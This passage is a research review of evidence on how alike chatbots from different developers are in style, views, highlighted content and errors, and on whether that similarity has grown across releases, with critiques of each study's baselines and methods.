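Word choice is much of what distinguishes the models' writing. ChatGPT's characteristic expressions included "certainly" and "such as", while Claude's included "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response was enough to identify the model with around 50% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues take the results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that the chatbots' responses also differ in meaning. That is probably true to some extent, but a translation also keeps the order of the points and much of the layout, so structure could account for some of the accuracy. Accuracy fell much further for summaries, which remove more of the structure, but stayed well above chance.

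High accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but not that they are large. A classifier could separate two chatbots perfectly if one always used curly quotation marks and the other straight ones, even if their answers were otherwise identical. So these results don't contradict the evidence for shared answers.

They also don't show that a company's style lasts. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on the three later versions. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%.

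Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, held up better. It adapts a language model separately to each family's text, then attributes a new text to the family whose adapted model gives it the highest probability. It also limits the influence of any one token, so that a few unusual words can't decide the result. Its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3% on later versions, and to 74.3% when the type of text changed as well. Changing only the type of text lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A company's models therefore keep only part of their style from one version to the next, as one would expect if habits like "delve" come and go.

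The strongest models can now recognize a developer's style without special training. Desai and colleagues gave them one text at a time, with no list of possible authors, and asked which model had written it. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were each right for about 98%. They rarely recognized the exact version. Fable 5.2 named it for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

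The results for the other eight developers were much worse, at 35% or less. All three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, to Claude. So the detectors almost always recognize Claude's writing, but a text they attribute to Claude may well be by another company's model. Sometimes they seem to choose Claude because the name is familiar, since their explanations mention few of its distinctive traits. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, they mention the same dry wit they find in Claude's writing, which is consistent with reports that Moonshot and Zhipu trained on Claude's outputs.

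### Similar meaning, different wording

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured separately how similar models' responses are in content and in style. They took prompts from Infinity-Chat, the collection used in the Artificial Hivemind study, and removed any instructions about style or format. After discarding incoherent and incomplete responses, they had at least 30 responses per prompt from each of 18 models, across 279 prompts. They compared these responses on 25 measures, from overall meaning to the use of bullet points.

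For each measure, they calculated three average distances. D_intra is the distance between two answers to the same prompt from the same model, and D_inter is the distance between two answers to the same prompt from different models. D_random is the distance between two responses picked at random from all the prompts and models. They combined the three into a normalized similarity:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

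N is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random response. For embedding similarity, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), which is 0.905 when calculated from the unrounded distances.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
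| Information, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

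BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models "say similar things in different words".

The value of N depends heavily on the random pairs, though. For embeddings, these pairs raise N because the two answers nearly always respond to different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the same weak baseline in the original Hivemind study. The agreement in meaning is less striking in the raw distances, where answers from different models are about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from one model.

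Stock openings have the opposite problem. Whether an answer starts with one probably depends more on the model than on the question, and random pairs mostly come from different models. Random pairs would therefore differ about as much as any two answers from different models, and N would be close to zero even if the models' habits differed only slightly. In raw distance, answers from different models are nearly five times as far apart in their openings as two answers from the same model, so the difference is real. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are an imperfect reference, and they treat N as a ranking.

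The contrast between meaning and wording is more reliable, since both depend on the question. But even a single model rarely repeats its own wording, with a BLEU distance of 0.837 between its own responses.

The choice of models limits how far these results apply to the best-known chatbots. Fifteen of the 18 come from five families of open models, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026, so some pairs of "different models" are successive versions from one developer. The other three are small commercial models, and none of the 18 is a Claude model.

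### What human readers notice

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses on a five-point scale, with three ratings for each pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, then meaning and form separately. Overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.714 after controlling for form) than with form (0.326 after controlling for meaning).

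Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Comparing the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a higher correlation, 0.606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave them 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. People judging form seem to look at layout, and the best predictor of their ratings was whether both responses used lists (0.590).

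The correlation of 0.417 is much lower than the figure of about 0.8 that Jain and colleagues found. Their responses covered eight types of task, whereas these pairs all answered open-ended questions, and pairs that are all fairly similar are perhaps harder to rank. Qiu and colleagues had also edited some pairs to vary the form while keeping the meaning, which probably weakened the link between embeddings and form. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 90 pairs, but a high embedding score is clearly poor evidence that two chatbots write alike.

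### Shared habits and house styles

Desai and colleagues pooled the reasons the detectors gave when they named the right developer, to find out what distinguishes each company's models. GPT's stories have clipped dialogue and one-line paragraphs, while its news articles point out gaps in the evidence and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude's stories end quietly and return to their opening, its opinion pieces treat the other side charitably, and its news articles put spaces around dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and gives invented people in its news articles very common names.

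Although a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, the descriptions from Anthropic's and Google's detectors largely agree. They also fit the measurements of Qiu and colleagues, who found some of the largest differences between models in openings, closings and formatting. The favourite names in Hamilton and Mimno's stories are also part of these house styles, since each name appears mainly in stories by one developer's models.

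The models differ in their openings, layouts and punctuation, but are more alike in the content of their answers, their grammar and their emotional tone. Recent models' prose is also similar in density. In fiction, lighthouses and voices "barely above a whisper" recur across models. Someone who consults two chatbots may therefore think the answers are more independent than they are, because they look different.

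## Do they hold the same views and make the same mistakes?

Chatbots with different styles can still hold the same views. A model's "view" here means only the answer it tends to give to a question on which reasonable people disagree. Views are hard to compare because the answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Mistakes are easier to compare because there is a right answer to check against, and shared mistakes are better evidence of a common cause than shared views are.

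### How researchers elicit a view

Researchers usually measure a model's views with questions from opinion polls. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues turned 1,506 Pew survey questions into a test called OpinionQA, to compare models' answers with those of American respondents. According to Jo, they found that fine-tuned models leaned left. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions.

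The question about education spending comes from this test. A researcher could put it to a model in two ways.

- *Forced choice*: what priority should higher spending on education have? The model must pick one of the survey's four options.
- *Open answer*: what should the federal government do about spending on education? The model can write anything.

A model that has to choose from a set of options might pick "a top priority", but when it can answer freely, it might set out the arguments on both sides without choosing. Neither result is wrong. The forced choice shows a preference that users might never see. The open answer is closer to normal use, but the researcher has to decide which option, if any, it supports.

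Even when the wording stays the same, results can depend on how answers are measured. Jo tested a small Llama model on questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show based on surveys of 100 people. When asked for something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The total probability the model gave to the human answers was close to zero for almost every question. But when Jo sampled 100 answers per question and grouped them by meaning, the model produced at least one of the human answers for about 70% of the questions.

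A third method hides the choice in an ordinary request. The essay *where do llm values come from* uses 43,960 requests by Zhang and colleagues, each of which brings two of 265 values into conflict. A judge model scores how far the response favours each value, from 0 to 6, and the value with the higher score wins. A statistical model then gives each value a strength *s*, so that value *i* beats value *j* with this probability:

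*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Two equally strong values each win half the time, and a value one point stronger than the other wins 73% of the time. The result is a ranking of values for each model.

### Values or refusals?

Leading models from different developers rank values differently, according to a test of 12 models, but the test is flawed because the top-scoring responses for some values are mostly refusals. A model can score highly on respect for intellectual property, for example, just by declining the request. The essay compares each model's ranking with the share of refusals among the top-scoring responses for each value. Claude models strongly favoured the values with many refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 strongly favoured those with few.

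Much of the apparent disagreement over 265 values may therefore be a single difference in how readily the models refuse. Users will notice that difference, and developers probably intend some of it, but it doesn't show whether the models would agree on a question they all answer.

### What counts as reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) uses questions that a model has little reason to refuse. American law often requires people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word, so a jury may have to decide how quickly a shop should have mopped up a spill. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI for 25 reasonable quantities, such as the length of a traffic stop. Each model answered each question 20 times with only a number. The researchers also recruited 500 people online, asking about half of them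 for the same reasonable quantities and the rest for ideal ones.

The table gives the median answers and the median absolute deviation. Half of all answers lie within that distance of the median.

| Reasonable quantity | Median, people | Median, models | Spread, people | Spread, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
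| Chance that a polluter pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement but give more uniform answers. However, of the 22 questions for which they report this measure of spread, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally spread on four and further apart on five, including the one on detention.

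Where the models did agree, they agreed across developers. At least half of their answers put the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50, whereas people's answers had a spread of $75. No developer supplied more than six of the 26 models, so models from at least three developers must have answered $50.

Almost all the models also told landlords to give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. Patel and colleagues object that this turns a flexible standard into a fixed rule, and they doubt that models could have found such answers in their training data. But models could have found some of them there, since California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, and federal law sets a 90-day period for removing an immigrant after a final order. The models may be repeating numbers from legal texts that few survey participants would know.

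The study also found that models favour the government and companies more than people do. The models allowed longer detention and longer waits for trial, and accepted non-compete agreements of 12 months, compared with 6 months for people. If some of these numbers come from statutes, they reflect familiarity with the law more than sympathy for the state. Patel and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They did not design the questions to detect political bias or ask the participants about their politics, so an unusually liberal sample could also explain the difference.

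All six developers' models were closer to the answers of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of the corresponding groups. The differences are small, though. The largest is for education, where average similarity was 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for others. The very low p-values come from thousands of simulated sets of answers, and running more simulations would lower them further. On one question about interest rates, models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Anthropic were significantly closer to men's answers than to women's. Patel and colleagues report no such result for OpenAI or xAI.

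### Which facts and passages matter

People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and the choice of facts in an explanation can reveal a view. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families write about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each. They split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied each other. For each model and topic, they then calculated the effective number of claims, the same measure as the effective number of answers. A more varied source needs a larger sample before all its claims appear, so they reduced the samples to the same estimated completeness before comparing them.

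GPT-5's claims were the most varied of any model's, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the true gap is larger because the web samples were less complete. When models could draw on search results, their average rose from about 940 to about 1,600.

These figures measure the variety within each model's answers, so they don't show whether two models choose the same facts. They also compare a single model with dozens of web authors, and most individual writers would probably show less variety than such a group too. False claims count as much as true ones, so variety doesn't guarantee quality. Small models made more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because large models memorize more, but small models may also make more mistakes.

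One of their results bears on whether the models share a viewpoint. They compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, which may have contributed.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared models directly. They used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made on 120 web pages for their own purposes. Eighteen models from 11 developers ranked each page's sentences by importance, and the researchers compared each model's top fifth with an equal number of sentences from each reader.

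Two people who both highlight the opening of an article will overlap even if they have little else in common. The measure therefore subtracts the overlap expected from the position and length of the sentences:

excess agreement = (|*A* ∩ *B*| − E|*A*′ ∩ *B*′|) / *b*

Here *A* and *B* are the two selections, *b* is the number of sentences in each, and *A*′ and *B*′ are random selections with similar positions and lengths. A typical page had 70 sentences, so each selection had 14. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of them, compared with 5.9 expected by chance. The difference of 2.8, divided by 14, gives 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, which gives 0.04.

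| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Median pair of models | 0.093 |
| Median pair of small models | 0.041 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

The best-known models agreed with each other far more than the typical pair did, while small models agreed no more than readers did. Models from the same country agreed about as much as models from different countries, with medians of 0.090 and 0.095.

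The comparison between models and readers is not quite fair, because the models were given an instruction and the readers weren't. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe reworded the instruction, a model kept 91% of its agreement with itself. When they asked it to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of choosing what was important, it kept only 39%. So part of the agreement between models probably comes from giving them all the same goal.

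The comparison also used the models' top choices, while readers who had highlighted too much had some of their highlights removed at random. When the models' highlights were removed at random too, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which is about three times the readers' figure instead of five. One of the two researchers runs the highlighting platform, but they disclose these problems.

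Leading models agree with each other about what to highlight far more than they agree with readers, which suggests that their agreement doesn't come mainly from being good at finding what matters. The best model's excess agreement with readers was 0.047 and the median model's was 0.021, compared with about 0.056 when the consensus of a group of readers was used to predict another reader's highlights. A shared preference for certain kinds of sentence doesn't seem to explain the models' agreement either, since none of 11 surface features reliably separated their choices from the readers' once length and position were equal.

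### The same wrong answers

Two pupils with identical correct answers may both have studied. If they share the same odd mistakes, the teacher will suspect a common source.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to multiple-choice tests. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. A question with *k* options has *k* − 1 wrong ones, so two models guessing among them at random would match with probability 1/(*k* − 1).

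| Test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, more accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the study's regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they would choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rising to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

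Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers so often that they may be directly connected. Models from Google and from Writer, an American company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that a question's three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of mistaken answers. Two independent test-takers who both get it wrong will match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, well above the one-third expected from random guessing. Errors in the answer key also increase matching, since accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

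*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question match. That gives a fairer test of whether a particular pair of models is unusually similar. But if nearly all models share a misconception, the correction treats the resulting matches as chance, which hides the convergence across models. To detect it, researchers would need to know which wrong answers people choose.

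A small test with a stricter baseline for chance agreement was inconclusive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. The models often and consistently chose the same wrong option, but one comparison included only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

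Other studies use questions with numerical answers and measure whether models err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models estimation problems, where the aim is to get a rough figure from limited information. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. The correlation *r* determines how many independent answers a pool of *n* answers is worth:

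*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.591 between models' errors, thirty models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise this above 1.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Suspected errors in the answer key affected 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed little. People might also make similar errors on these problems, but the correlation between their errors is unknown.

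The high correlation between models' forecasting errors is less convincing evidence of similarity than it appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But forecasters who answer the same question face the same outcome, which alone makes their errors similar. Two forecasters whose probabilities vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no relation to the outcomes, would have an error correlation of 0.86 if half the events occurred. The human range comes from earlier research, so it isn't a matched comparison.

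*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides a better control. It tested how well models judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. All the models judged the same pairs, so if misleading questions were the whole explanation, the open-weight models should have shared more of the errors. However, the open-weight models were less accurate, and their additional mistakes could have diluted the correlation. The contrast was also weaker on a second benchmark, and the study does not identify a cause.

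Shared errors limit the value of asking several models the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Data, raters or company policy?

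Models' shared views could come from the training data, the people who rate answers, or company policy. These sources are hard to separate because a developer carries out its policy largely by choosing data and telling raters what to prefer.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of data directly. The researchers took 200 OpinionQA questions on which most Republicans and most Democrats gave different answers, and trained base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute on 11 mixtures, from entirely one party's answers to entirely the other's.

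All three models exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. If 70% of those answers were Democratic, the models sided with the Democrats more than 70% of the time when they sided with either party. The full probabilities showed the same exaggeration, so it wasn't just a result of counting each model's most probable answer. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. How much they exaggerated depended more on the training method than on the base model.

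So if rival companies train on data with the same slight slant, their models could end up sharing a stronger one. But Liu and colleagues used narrow multiple-choice training, and commercial models learn from far more varied material. The exaggeration also mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In Parikh's census, by contrast, reasoning made models' one-word answers more conventional, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the task.

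The Olmo models show how a developer's choices can change a model's values, sometimes in ways the developer may not have intended. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed a small Olmo 3 model through its training. Values related to safety became stronger during SFT and weaker during preference optimization. Developer policy plausibly explains the rise, since *where do llm values come from* notes that the SFT data included examples chosen to teach safe behaviour. The final stage, RLVR, changed little, perhaps because its rewards depended on checkable answers.

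To test whether the preference data explained the fall, Sun, Conmy and Engels compared the model's internal activity for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. Without any further training, this measure predicted which values would rise or fall, with a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse, so the method may have detected that one trait instead of many separate values. The result is good evidence that the data changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it taught a broad set of values.

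Later training does not always remove a slant acquired during SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, largely preserved the values learned in SFT, while DPO could amplify a stance the model already leaned towards. Liu and colleagues found that DPO on balanced data barely changed an existing political leaning, but another round of SFT on balanced data removed it.

None of these experiments isolates the influence of the human raters. Liu and colleagues built their training examples from survey majorities, and the Olmo study tracks a single model. To do so, researchers would have to train the same model on ratings from different groups of people, keeping the prompts and candidate answers fixed.

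## Has the similarity grown from one generation to the next?

Studies that compare releases over several years seem to contradict each other. One finds that chatbots' answers are converging, another finds them diverging on most measures, and a third finds no general trend. They disagree largely because they measure different things on different models.

### Three years of releases

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in the distance between rival developers' models. They gave the Alternative Uses Test and 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat to 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The releases fell in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine periods of three release months each. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between models from different developers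 and fitted a straight line:

*d* = α + β*b* + ε

Here *d* is the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompts, *b* is the period number, from 1 to 9, and ε is the error. The slope β is the average change in *d* from one period to the next.

| Prompts | Slope per period | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | −0.01385 | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 |
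| Infinity-Chat | −0.00167 | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 |

Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, the fitted distance falls by 0.111 (about 22%) for Alternative Uses and by 0.013 (about 4%) for Infinity-Chat. So the models converged considerably on a test that asks for unusual uses of a shoe or a hammer, but only slightly on the kinds of request people actually make.

Some developers release far more models than others. To keep the most prolific developers from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues picked one model per developer at random in each period, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every slope was negative on both sets of prompts, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents each developer. But the repetitions reuse the same prompts and answers, so they are not independent confirmations. They also can't make up for having few models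 in the earliest periods, which influence the line most.

The study does not control for model size or answer length. Length could matter a lot on the Alternative Uses Test, because the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text. If newer models' lists have become more alike in length and layout, the method may count that as convergence of ideas. On the same test, Wenger and Kenett found that the gap between models and people halved when they kept only one-word answers.

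### Repetition can look like convergence

Patel and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each model, so they can't tell whether rival models have moved closer together or each has become more repetitive. Both changes reduce the distance between models. For embeddings compared by cosine, the average distance between models A and B splits into two parts:

*D*_inter = ½(*D*_A + *D*_B) + *G*

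*D*_A and *D*_B are the average distances between two answers from the same model. *G* depends only on how far apart the two models' average embeddings are.

Suppose two answers from the same model are 0.10 apart on average, for both models, and *G* is 0.08. Answers from different models will then be 0.18 apart on average. If both models become more repetitive, so that *D*_A and *D*_B fall to 0.06, the distance between models falls by 22%, to 0.14, even though neither model's average answer has moved. That drop is as large as the whole trend on the Alternative Uses Test.

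Someone who consulted both chatbots would find their answers more alike in either case, but the explanations would differ. Each company could make its own model more repetitive without any influence from its rivals, whereas a fall in *G* would mean the models' typical answers were becoming more similar.

### More repetitive, but further apart

Qiu and colleagues could separate changes within models from changes between models because they had many answers per prompt from every model. They compared the fifteen open models in their study, five for each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so the models mostly became more repetitive. But distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those.

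On some measures, answers from the same model became more similar while answers from different models became less similar. One of these measures compares how common the words in two answers are. The average distance on this measure fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within models but rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between them.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | −10.0% |
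| Information, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

The result in the first row matches the finding of Patel and colleagues, who also embedded whole responses. The second row seems to contradict the first, but the two measures depend on different aspects of an answer.

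The sentence-level measure matches each sentence in one response with the most similar sentence in the other, wherever it appears. The average of these similarities is *P* in one direction and *R* in the other, and the overall score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If two chatbots explain how to manage a classroom and both write about rules, routines and praise, the embeddings of their responses will be close. But if one suggests letting pupils write the rules and the other posting them on the wall, few of their sentences will match well. The models may increasingly agree on what an answer should cover while differing more in what they recommend.

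That would make both papers right, and the sentence-level measure is the better guide to whether people see two answers as similar in meaning. Still, part of the 9.6% rise could come from the growing difference in length between the models' answers. When one answer is much longer, its extra sentences may have no close match in the other, even if it repeats every point the shorter one makes.

The sample of models is also small, with five models per year forming only ten pairs. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling prompts, not models, so their result would probably hold for other prompts of the same kind but may not hold for other developers. All fifteen models are small enough for researchers to run themselves, while Patel and colleagues included the leading commercial models. The evidence for growing repetition within models is stronger, since the increase appears in all five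 groups of measures, from meaning to layout.

### Release order in the census

Parikh tested for a trend in the one-word answers from his census. For 58 models from six developers, he correlated each model's surprisal with its place in its developer's order of release. Because he compared models only with others from the same developer, the arrival of new developers whose models give more common answers could not create a trend. The correlation was −0.27, so newer models tended to give more common answers. When he shuffled the release order within each developer's series 20,000 times, about 4% of the shuffles produced a correlation at least this strong (p = 0.042).

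The trend weakened when he also compared only models of the same size tier. A developer's series often mixes large flagship models with small, fast ones. Google's, for example, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.6 Flash. With the two tiers separated, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

The average hides clear differences between developers, as the table shows.

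| Series | An early model (bits) | A recent model (bits) | Correlation with release order, within tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 (2.06) | GPT-6.1 Sol (1.24) | −0.47 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 Flash (1.63) | 3.8 Flash (1.20) | −0.89 |
| Grok | 4.20 (1.82) | 4.7 (1.20) | −0.60 |
| Qwen flagships | 2.5 72B (1.98) | 3.8 2.4T (1.20) | −0.70 |
| Claude flagships | Opus 4.1 (1.32) | Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) | +0.40 |

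Four of the six developers' models became more conformist. Claude's did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score in the census. Some fifth-generation models then scored higher, with Fable 5 at 1.76 and Opus 5 at 1.67, but the reversal was uneven. From version 5 to 5.5, Sonnet rose from 1.19 to 1.98 while Opus fell to 1.35. Fable 5.1 also fell, to 1.30.

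Fable 5 consistently favours less conventional answers than Sonnet 5, so randomness does not explain the difference. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category, Fable 5 still scored 1.81 bits, compared with 1.08 for Sonnet 5. The census cannot show what Anthropic changed.

Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh chose to leave Claude out after seeing the data and treats that figure as exploratory. Removing a series that runs against a trend makes the trend look stronger. The census supports a decline at several companies, but it doesn't show that each new generation is more conformist.

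Where conformity increased, it did so most in categories where one answer already dominated. In those categories, developers' newest models averaged 0.48 bits and their oldest averaged 1.04. In the categories with the most varied answers, the newest models averaged 2.51 bits and the oldest 2.90.

Surprisal is a weak measure of change over time because the census scores every model against the same pool, most of which is recent. An old model might seem original only because the usual answers have changed since its release. Parikh checked this by scoring the models against pools with equal numbers from three eras, and the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.986). But even a balanced pool mixes generations, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 agreed with its rivals in 2023 more or less than GPT-6.1 Sol agrees with its rivals now.

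### Two models from one base

DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 come close to a natural experiment. Both descend from the V3 base model, according to Parikh, who relies on DeepSeek's release notes. DeepSeek made v3-0324 by repeating the later stages of training, partly with reasoning distilled from its R1 model. It made v3.2 through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, without a separate pretraining run.

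The older model, v3-0324, scores 1.61 bits, and the newer one, v3.2, scores 3.23, the third highest score in the census. On average, the other models are about a third as likely to give v3.2's answers as v3-0324's. In 35 of the 96 categories, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times, while v3.2 did so in only 7. When asked for a language, v3.2 sometimes chose Esperanto or Swahili, and when asked for a dance, it sometimes chose the Charleston.

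Most of the difference comes from how widely v3.2 samples. At a temperature of zero, the scores are 1.48 and 2.03, so the gap shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55. But the models also have different preferences, since their most frequent answers differ in 40 categories. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh ran both models through the same hosting company and found the same contrast, so the host does not seem to be the cause.

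This is good evidence that a base model does not determine how conventional the models built from it will be. It is weaker evidence about which part of training matters, because DeepSeek changed several things at once and the "continued training" may have included a lot of new text.

The comparison also counts against the simplest version of accumulated optimization, in which every further round of training narrows the answers, because the later model gave more varied answers. The variety did not last, since DeepSeek's two v4 models score 1.81 and 1.89. A release date is a poor guide to how strongly a developer has selected for high scores, and outsiders rarely know how much of the last model's training a new one inherits. The series therefore rule out a steady decline at every company, but they can't show whether stronger selection narrows a model's answers.

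### Narrower grammar, but no clear fall in creativity

Two other studies compare generations without measuring the similarity between models.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had two generations of models write the opening paragraphs of news stories from *New York Times* headlines. The first group consisted of early Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, all released before October 2023. The second included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The researchers analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English, which identifies the constructions in a sentence and assigns each word a grammatical type, such as a verb that takes a direct object. They measured variety by entropy and by the Simpson index:

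*D* = 1 − Σ *p*²

Here *p* is the share of each construction or type, so *D* is the probability that two picked at random will differ.

The newer models used a less varied mix of constructions and word types than the older ones. The newspaper's own paragraphs hardly changed between the two periods, so a change in the news itself probably doesn't explain the difference. The newer models wrote longer sentences, averaging 22 to 29 tokens instead of 18 to 20, but the grammar program could analyse them more easily. They used fewer names, dates and quantities and more phrases like "killing all on board". Gude and colleagues suspect that the newer models more often avoid stating facts that might be wrong.

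But the first group consisted of base models, which continued the text, while the newer models in the second had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers told the newer models to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of several sentences. The difference between the groups could therefore come from assistant training or the prompt, even if there is no trend among assistants. Mistral 7B appears in both groups, but as a base model in the first and an assistant in the second.

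*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) tested 14 models in early 2025 and found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the Divergent Association Task, GPT-4o scored on average at the 43rd percentile of human participants, whereas an earlier study had put GPT-4 at the 83rd in 2023. On the Alternative Uses Test, GPT-4o's originality did not differ significantly from GPT-4's two years earlier.

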